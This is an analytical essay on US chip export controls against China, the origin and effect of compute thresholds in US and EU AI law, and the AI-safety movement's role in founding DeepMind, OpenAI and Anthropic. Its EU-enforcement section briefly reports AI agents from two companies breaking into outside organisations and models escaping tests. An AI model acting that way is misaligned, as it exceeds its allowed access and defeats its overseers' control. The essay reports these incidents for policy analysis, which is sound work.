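The early loopholes had a measurable effect. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even though China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%. In hindsight, Buchanan would have based the 2022 limit on how much computation a chip does for its size, which chipmakers can't get around by slowing the chip's connection. He would also have restricted memory chips sooner.

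He also regrets that the United States negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese over chipmaking machines when it could have applied the foreign direct product rule to the machines from the start. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, noted that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. Some of that increase was stockpiling by Chinese companies, which expected a ban and bought far more equipment than they needed.

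Enforcement was limited throughout. Estevez puts the number of federal agents at about 175, with two export control officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. He thinks smuggling brings in too few chips to matter much, and worries more about Chinese companies that legally rent computing power in other countries. CNAS (2023) had warned that the controls could not reliably hold back dangerous AI systems because of smuggling and cloud access.

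Trump's administration had itself banned the H20 earlier in 2025, so its reversal was less of a retreat than it looked. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang persuaded the president to drop the ban by arguing that America gains if China depends on American chips. Allowing the H200 was a bigger concession. Estevez says the chip is several times better than the limit his bureau had set, and both he and Sullivan would have refused to allow it.

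Policy has since moved in both directions. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America's Chips War With China*, a commentary supporting the controls, reports that the Trump administration decided to keep advanced American chips from Chinese companies operating outside mainland China. In 2026 Congress was considering the Match Act, which would apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines, a step Buchanan wishes the government had taken in 2022.

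### How far behind is China?

Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones, but their models are only months behind. Sullivan calls the difference in computing power "night and day" and says the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, would name it as his biggest obstacle. Estevez says China still can't make comparable chips in 2026 and has to link more of its weaker ones together, which takes more money and electricity. He never expected a huge gap between the two countries' models.

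A little arithmetic shows why the small gap is surprising. Rasser and Wolf cite a trend in which the computation used to train leading models doubled about every ten months. If computing power were all that mattered, a developer with k times less of it would trail by

10 × log₂(k) months.

Developers with half as much computing power would lag by ten months, and those with an eighth as much would lag by thirty. A gap of less than ten months implies that the best Chinese developers train with more than half as much computing power as their American rivals, or that they make up the difference in other ways, perhaps with better methods or by learning from what others have already worked out. They may also use restricted chips. Huawei said in April 2026 that DeepSeek had adapted its latest model to run on Huawei's chips, but some reports suggest that DeepSeek trained the model on restricted Nvidia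 chips.

Chhabra argues that we should compare China's position with where it would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and energy. That is correct, so a small gap doesn't prove either that the controls failed or that they worked. They probably made Chinese AI more expensive and somewhat slower to advance, but nobody has measured these effects well.

### Less risk, or a faster race?

For someone worried about catastrophe, slowing China is useful mainly if it lets the leading developers be more careful. Buchanan makes a similar argument on national security grounds, saying that the lead only gives the United States time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use that time. So far, American developers have used little of their lead to slow down. Their closest competitors are one another, so a longer lead over China removes only one of their reasons to hurry.

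The opposing argument is close to the one Open Philanthropy made when it funded CSET, which was that pursuing superiority could feed an arms race. Sullivan called for that pursuit in September 2022, when he said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Former CSET staff helped to put the policy into practice. It also showed China that the American government considered AI decisive, which gave China a reason to invest more.

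Steinfeld (2025) argues that the controls push Chinese companies to develop technology that the United States may be unable to control. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the policy largely a failure from the first day and describes cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market as "a cure worse than the disease". Estevez and Chhabra reply that China was already committed to making its own chips. In 2015 it had published a plan for industrial self-sufficiency, and the American measures against Huawei had confirmed that depending on the United States was risky.

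They are probably right about China's government, but less so about its companies. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for AI chips, whatever the government wanted. The ban gave those customers a reason to buy from Huawei and help improve its products. Khan and Flynn predicted this problem in 2020 and proposed blocking the chipmaking machines but still selling the chips. The 2022 policy blocked both. That could work only if the machine controls were tight enough to stop Chinese factories from meeting the new demand, but Washington left those controls to negotiation.

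The effect on the risk of war is even harder to judge. The controls could raise the risk, because a country that can't buy Taiwan's best chips loses less if a war destroys the factories that make them. Research on whether trade prevents war is mixed, however. The controls could also lower the risk by delaying the moment when a rising power overtakes an established one, if that is when conflict is most likely.

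Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reports that China retaliated in December 2024 by banning exports of key chipmaking minerals to the United States and opening an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Estevez blames tariffs, not chip controls, for the more damaging restrictions on rare earths that followed in 2025, though he accepts that China learned from America how to use a chokepoint. The rivalry didn't rule out all cooperation. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, although it took a year to negotiate a statement that Sullivan considered obvious.

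Chip controls could in principle help secure a larger agreement on AI. Estevez compares them with arms control, in which countries trade things they consider vital for a greater gain. If China learns to do without American chips, the United States will have less to trade. In 2025 the United States used its controls to bargain for other things. It lifted new restrictions on chip design software after China agreed to resume some sales of rare earths, and it let Nvidia sell the H20 in exchange for a share of the revenue.

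## Where did compute thresholds in law come from, and what have they done?

Compute thresholds put a legal duty on anyone who trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power, whereas chip controls limit who can buy advanced AI chips. The idea of thresholds came largely from the AI safety community. Without it, lawmakers would probably have chosen another trigger that covered much the same companies. The practical effects have been small so far. The American threshold ended a month before the release of the first model known to exceed it. By early December 2026, the European threshold had led to questions for developers but no fines.

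### Why count computation?

A law that requires developers to test their most dangerous models needs a way to identify those models before they are tested. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. Training compute also tracks capability to some extent, as the scaling laws describe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", but a useful one to build on because it is relatively easy to measure.

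For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

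C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure. The model is therefore well over the European threshold of 10²⁵ but is at 38% of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

Few companies can afford to exceed either threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $140 million, and 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million.

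People still disagreed about whether rules for large models would protect small companies. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico article from October 2023, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy argued that such rules would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and give start-ups an advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour companies already ahead. His objection is stronger against licensing than against a duty to file reports. But the European threshold is low enough to affect young companies. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, from a French start-up less than a year old at the time, took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

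### How the idea reached lawmakers

In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors, some at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed how a law could define such models, for example as any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the same number.

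| Measure | Threshold | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| EU AI Act (agreed December 2023) | 10²⁵ | The Commission can add models below the line |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10²⁶ | Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | 10²⁶ | A similar revenue test, after amendments |

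The shared threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is weak evidence that the paper influenced the order. GPT-4, the largest known model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so anyone who wanted a round number above every existing model would have arrived at the same figure.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT made such rules hard to leave out, although France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding ones in November 2023. Negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations a few weeks after Biden's order. The Commission said this would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The public record doesn't show who proposed the figure or how much the American example mattered.

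In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) pointed out that regulators were relying more and more on compute thresholds, though there was little scholarship on them. By then, both thresholds were already in place.

The safety community's role is clearest in California. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties.

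### RAND's part in the American order

RAND's involvement is the best but also the most disputed evidence that safety funding influenced the executive order. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants.

That April, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, was circulating a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and he asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made this request because the plan wasn't final. It also said that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

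According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. Politico later reported that Alstott and others at RAND had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4 of the order, which contains the compute threshold. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

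Both accounts appear in a September 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (Cruz 2024). Cruz also claimed that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it. The letter is a hostile source, in which Cruz presents the order as part of a campaign of censorship and describes Open Philanthropy's money as funding for work on AI risk, though most of it was for biosecurity. But RAND does not deny that it helped, and Matheny made his claim before the order came out, so he was not taking credit after the fact.

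There is good evidence that the White House used RAND's work, but poor evidence on whether that work changed the order. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, but the drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether RAND proposed a threshold based on compute, supplied the number, or only edited the wording of a decision officials had already made.

Officials may well have thought of measuring computation themselves. Ben Buchanan, by then the White House's special adviser on AI, already believed that computing power drove AI progress, and the government had just written chip rules around operations per second. But Buchanan was hardly independent of RAND's leadership. According to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny had hired him into the White House from CSET. The order would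 probably still have had a compute threshold without RAND, but the chance of that without the whole safety community seems lower than one in five.

### What would they have used instead?

Lawmakers could have used several triggers other than compute. For example, the voluntary safety promises that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023 covered models "overall more powerful" than the best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. That standard is good enough for a promise, but a company facing a legal duty needs to know in advance whether the duty applies.

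European officials already had a precedent for rules based on user numbers in their law on online platforms, which places extra duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act also lists 10,000 registered business users as one sign that a model has a large impact on the market. American states could have relied on revenue alone. President Trump's order of June 2026 uses a model's hacking ability instead of a compute threshold.

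Any of these triggers would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but some would have applied later than others. A model has no users or revenue until its developer releases it, so rules based on each model's users or revenue would miss a dangerous model that a company was still testing or had kept for its own staff. The break-in at Hugging Face mainly involved an unreleased model. A rule based on the whole company's revenue would avoid this problem but would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell.

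### Which models crossed the lines?

Most developers no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, including these:

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
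| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 15 |

Some of these estimates are rough. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI often works backwards from the model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the estimate for Claude 3 Opus were 2.2 times too high, the true figure would be about 7 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold. Epoch AI listed another 22 models that might have crossed that threshold.

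Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3 as the first model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the month before Grok-3's release, so no released model is known to have exceeded the order's main threshold during the fifteen months it was in force.

The order still had some effect, because it also covered companies that were planning such a model or had very large computing clusters. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used emergency production powers to make developers report information, including safety test results. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it. xAI did much of Grok-3's training while the order was in force and should have reported it. There is no public record of whether it did, or of what officials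 did with the reports they received.

### Europe begins to enforce

Under the AI Act, developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the Commission, its AI Office spent that year receiving information from developers and discussing how they assessed and reduced risks.

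Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in August, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of developers above the compute threshold included only about a dozen, so either many more had crossed it within a year or the Commission also wrote to companies below it.

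It then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. In November the Commission asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December.

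The inquiry may fail because of an exemption unrelated to compute. The Act does not cover research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this includes the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a test. If the lawyers are right, the exemption removes much of the advantage of a trigger that works before release.

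The Commission also depends on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from safety organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, including those about compute. Epoch AI's margins of error suggest that compute claims would be hard to verify from outside for any model near the threshold.

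The threshold has probably made little difference to the inquiry so far. Almost any European rule for advanced AI would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, and their agents' break-ins would have prompted questions anyway. The duty to manage the risk of losing control of a model matters more to the inquiry than the compute threshold that triggers it.

### Is the number already obsolete?

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that year that, as training methods improve, the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP to reach in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2026.

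DeepSeek soon provided an example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, the formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests.

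The training total also leaves out the extra computing that reasoning models such as R1 do to improve their answers after a user asks a question. And a company can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which passes on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the threshold is meant to pick out models for closer attention, including capability tests. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, recommend pairing the threshold with such tests. They add that a model trained with more compute still tends to do better when run-time compute is equal.

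This is a good answer for harmless models above the line, since testing can clear them, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the line, which nobody has to test. There will also be more harmless models above the line. Epoch AI projected about 30 models over 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so regulators will have to raise the line or deal with far more companies. Raising it would exempt more of the capable models that were trained with less compute.

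Arnold and Bernardo therefore think a way to update the rule is perhaps its most important part, and they criticise the final version of SB 1047 for providing almost no way to do so. The EU is better prepared, because the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, including after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. In California, a state agency reviews the definition every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change it.

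## Did early warnings about AI risk help create the leading AI companies?

People who took the risk of advanced AI seriously helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the main companies subject to compute thresholds. Without the early warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not exist in any recognisable form. DeepMind's founders had other reasons to build powerful AI and might well have found other funding.

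The warnings came from a small circle centred on the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, set it up with two others in 2000. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its official mission until 2006 was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. The institute therefore attracted people who hoped to build such a system and people who feared one, and many belonged to both groups. Anyone who came to believe that machines might soon surpass humans had reason both to worry and to try to build those machines first.

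The evidence for each link between these people and the companies varies a lot:

| Link | Evidence that it was causal |
|---|---|
| Ties to the Singularity Institute got DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel | Strong |
| DeepMind needed Thiel's money to get started | Moderate |
| DeepMind needed money from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder worried about AI | Weak |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* moved Musk and Altman to act | Moderate |
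| A 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to OpenAI | Weak |
| Fear of Google led to OpenAI | Strong |
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant led to OpenAI's founding | None, because the grant came later |
| Concern about safety led OpenAI staff to start Anthropic | Strong |
| Safety-minded investors determined how much money Anthropic had at first | Strong |

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

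Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, is the company's most direct link to the early warnings. He wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. But he has also said he came to expect human-level AI after reading Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, in about 2001. He might have wanted to build it even without the warnings.

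Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, had less to do with the circle. Sebastian Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), presents him as a scientist who wanted knowledge for its own sake and was "never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in *Book review* on LessWrong). But Hassabis did share the view that powerful AI would be safest if a single team of the best researchers built it.

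In 2010 DeepMind's founders needed money for a company that would have nothing to sell for years. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was helping to fund the Singularity Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there so he could have one minute with Thiel. *Book Review*, on the blog Millicosm, retells Mallaby's version, in which Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, then invested about £1.4 million.

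These accounts agree about the conference but disagree about whose role was decisive. If Hassabis had already been planning his approach for a year, he would probably have found another way to reach Thiel. Mallaby also gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund. In a podcast summarised by Shortform (2026), Mallaby says Nosek championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end, and that Thiel encouraged his partners to back such unpopular ideas.

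Thiel's later behaviour also suggests that he was looking for a neglected investment more than a safe path to AI. According to *Book review*, he declined to invest more in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The idea's growing popularity would not have been a reason to stop for someone who had invested mainly for safety. However, Thiel had funded the Singularity Institute for years before he met Hassabis, which may be why he took the pitch seriously.

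Tallinn took up AI risk after reading Yudkowsky's work, and people sometimes describe him as one of DeepMind's original funders. He corrected this in a forum thread, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His investment fund missed the first round, took part in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, so his stake would have been worth about £4 million. The stake was enough to get him a hearing, but other investors could easily have supplied the money.

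DeepMind had other possible backers at the beginning. Neuron Makers, a website about the history of AI, lists the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing among DeepMind's early investors, although it calls the company "close to unfundable" by the usual logic of venture capital. Founders Fund, which backed DeepMind, also invested early in Vicarious, another start-up that set out in 2010 to build human-like AI. The firm evidently didn't need Yudkowsky to interest it in such ideas, but the fact that it backed both companies suggests that few other investors were willing to. That shortage ended after October 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and large companies began bidding for researchers.

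If Founders Fund had refused to invest, there is perhaps a 50% chance that DeepMind would have found other funding within a year, and a 25% chance that its founders would have started it in about 2013 instead. Otherwise they would probably have joined an existing laboratory. Google already had a deep learning team by 2011.

### How OpenAI began

DeepMind's sale to Google gave Musk and Altman their reason to start a rival. Hassabis had helped to alarm Musk about AI. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, the two men discussed the dangers of AI in 2012, and Musk then invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. *Book review* reports that Musk may have prompted Google's purchase by boasting about the investment to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind and turned against Hassabis after losing to Google.

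Musk was already worried about AI when *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. A month later he recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book probably strengthened his fear, and it gave him a respectable source to cite.

The book's influence on Altman is easier to see. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, for reading drafts of this post and its sequel. Three months later he proposed a new AI laboratory to Musk. The timing is consistent with the book having influenced him, but Altman had been interested in AI since he was a student, and Bostrom may have given him arguments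 for something he already wanted to do.

The evidence that the Puerto Rico conference helped create OpenAI is weaker. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, held the conference in January 2015. Musk, Hassabis, Legg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who became one of OpenAI's founders. Musk gave the institute $10 million for safety research soon afterwards. But Altman wasn't on the list of participants, and Sutskever joined the plan for OpenAI only after a dinner with Altman and Musk that summer. They might have recruited him even if he hadn't attended the conference.

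Better evidence came out of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of betraying its charitable mission. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages from 2015 onwards. In May 2015, Altman wrote that someone other than Google should build AI first and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up programme he ran. In June he called safety "a first-class requirement" and proposed that five people govern the technology, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

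The emails also show how much Musk feared DeepMind, years before the case reached a jury. He wanted the founders to announce $1 billion in funding, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message in which two of his co-founders recalled his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

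Musk's courtroom account of the founding is less reliable. In April 2026 he testified that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he placed this conversation in 2015. Isaacson dates their quarrel to Musk's birthday party in 2013, and *The New York Times* to a birthday party in July 2015. If July 2015 is right, Altman had already proposed the company and Musk had replied "Agree on all" to his plan. The insult would then fail the hoop test as an explanation of OpenAI's founding, though it might have made Musk more determined. Musk also implied that OpenAI was his idea, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026), but the released correspondence begins with Altman's proposal.

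Rivalry is another possible motive. Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* covers Altman's testimony that Musk asked for 90% of the equity when the founders discussed a profit-making arm in 2017. Altman said they had started OpenAI in the belief that nobody should control AGI alone. If his account is accurate, Musk objected less to one person controlling AGI than to that person being Hassabis or Page. But if Musk had only wanted to win, he could have started an ordinary company in 2015 instead of giving at least $38 million to a nonprofit.

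The verdict doesn't resolve this. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. Whether Altman meant what he wrote also doesn't matter very much to the question of whether the warnings helped create OpenAI. If he exaggerated his fears to win Musk over, he did so because Musk took the warnings seriously and had money to spend.

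The mission helped with hiring too. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, then raised this to $275,000, plus stock in Y Combinator's start-ups. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. The announcement promised to benefit humanity without any obligation to make money, which would also have appealed to researchers who had never worried about superintelligence. Sutskever wrote privately that sharing all their research was the right strategy for recruitment, but that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI.

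Google, Facebook and Microsoft would all have had AI laboratories without OpenAI, but it is hard to think of anyone else who would have donated enough to start a new one. OpenAI says its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Few people would give that much to a laboratory with no product unless they expected AI to change the world. If nobody had warned about AI risk, the chance of a similar independent laboratory by 2018 would have been perhaps one in five, and Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google.

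### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came fifteen months after OpenAI launched, so it does not prove that the safety community created OpenAI, although some critics treat it as proof. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee safety and governance.

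The funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work its money would pay for. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money, noted that OpenAI was mostly advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Karnofsky unusually good knowledge of OpenAI but make his judgement harder to treat as independent.

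The grant equaled about 22% of the roughly $135 million in donations that OpenAI's nonprofit raised. It may have helped more than a 22% share normally would, because Musk told his co-founders in September 2017 that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to remaining a nonprofit, and he left in February 2018. But OpenAI had other donors, and Altman seems to have welcomed the grant without depending on it. Without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have asked those donors for more or opened its for-profit arm somewhat earlier than March 2019.

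Karnofsky defended the decision in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, but didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, which he called "highly debatable". He said that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions, not just to give OpenAI a boost. It's hard to identify decisions he changed, because board members mostly exert influence in private. He left the board in 2021, the year Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it. She was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. The grant therefore had some connection to OpenAI's most serious crisis, although it played no part in the company's creation.

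### Anthropic's founders and their money

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said they left to pursue their own vision with people they trusted, not because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes a struggle over power and personalities as well as safety. These explanations are compatible, because people who believe a technology could be catastrophic have more reason than most to care who is in charge of it.

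Anthropic's founders could attract money because of what they had built at OpenAI. Amodei's safety team there wanted to train AI systems on human feedback, but OpenAI's first GPT model, GPT-1, was too limited for a useful conversation about human values. Hao reports that Amodei therefore worked with Alec Radford, who had built GPT-1, to train larger models, up to GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. For GPT-3, Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as it could and delay the release, so that it would have a lead and time to make the model safe.

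A safety argument therefore helped produce GPT-3, but OpenAI had other reasons to build it. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scale, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest risk available. Hao also concludes that nobody else was ready to spend so much on scaling until ChatGPT's success showed that it was worthwhile.

That goes a little too far, because other companies were already building larger language models. In the year after GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, Nvidia trained one with 8.3 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. The largest had thus grown by a factor of 11 in twelve months. At the same rate, a model as big as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have taken another

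log(175/17) / log(17/1.5) ≈ 0.96 years,

which means early 2021, about nine months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The true delay would probably have been longer. These companies were partly responding to GPT-2, each step was far more expensive than the last, and Hao describes Google's executives turning down a proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model. One to two years is a reasonable guess if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-2, and more if it had never existed.

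Most of Anthropic's early money came from people who shared its founders' concerns. Tallinn led the first large investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the team from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, led the second in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The movement had made AI risk a priority. His companies supplied about $500 million of the second round's $580 million, or 71% of the total for both rounds.

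Commercial investors were also funding new AI companies by then, but with smaller sums. Cohere, which former Google researchers started in 2019, raised about $165 million between September 2021 and February 2022, under a quarter of Anthropic's $704 million. Investors would surely have been interested in the people who built GPT-3, so Anthropic could probably have started in 2021 without money from its friends in the safety community. But it would have had to train smaller models or find customers sooner, at least until Google invested in early 2023.

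Ambitious researchers often leave large companies to start their own, and some of OpenAI's staff might have done so by 2022 even if none of them had worried about catastrophe. But they would have been less likely to leave as a group or to make safety research a central part of the new company. Anthropic also wouldn't exist without OpenAI, where most of its founders had worked together, so any credit or blame the early warnings deserve for OpenAI extends to Anthropic.

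### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also quotes. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

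Altman's remark about OpenAI deserves some weight because he himself made the decision to start it. He had no part in DeepMind's first funding, so his remark about that adds nothing to the accounts of people who did. He also had a reason to exaggerate. By 2023 Yudkowsky was among the best-known critics of companies like OpenAI, and telling him that he had hastened what he feared was partly a taunt. Yudkowsky had never recommended starting OpenAI and had said that its launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival.

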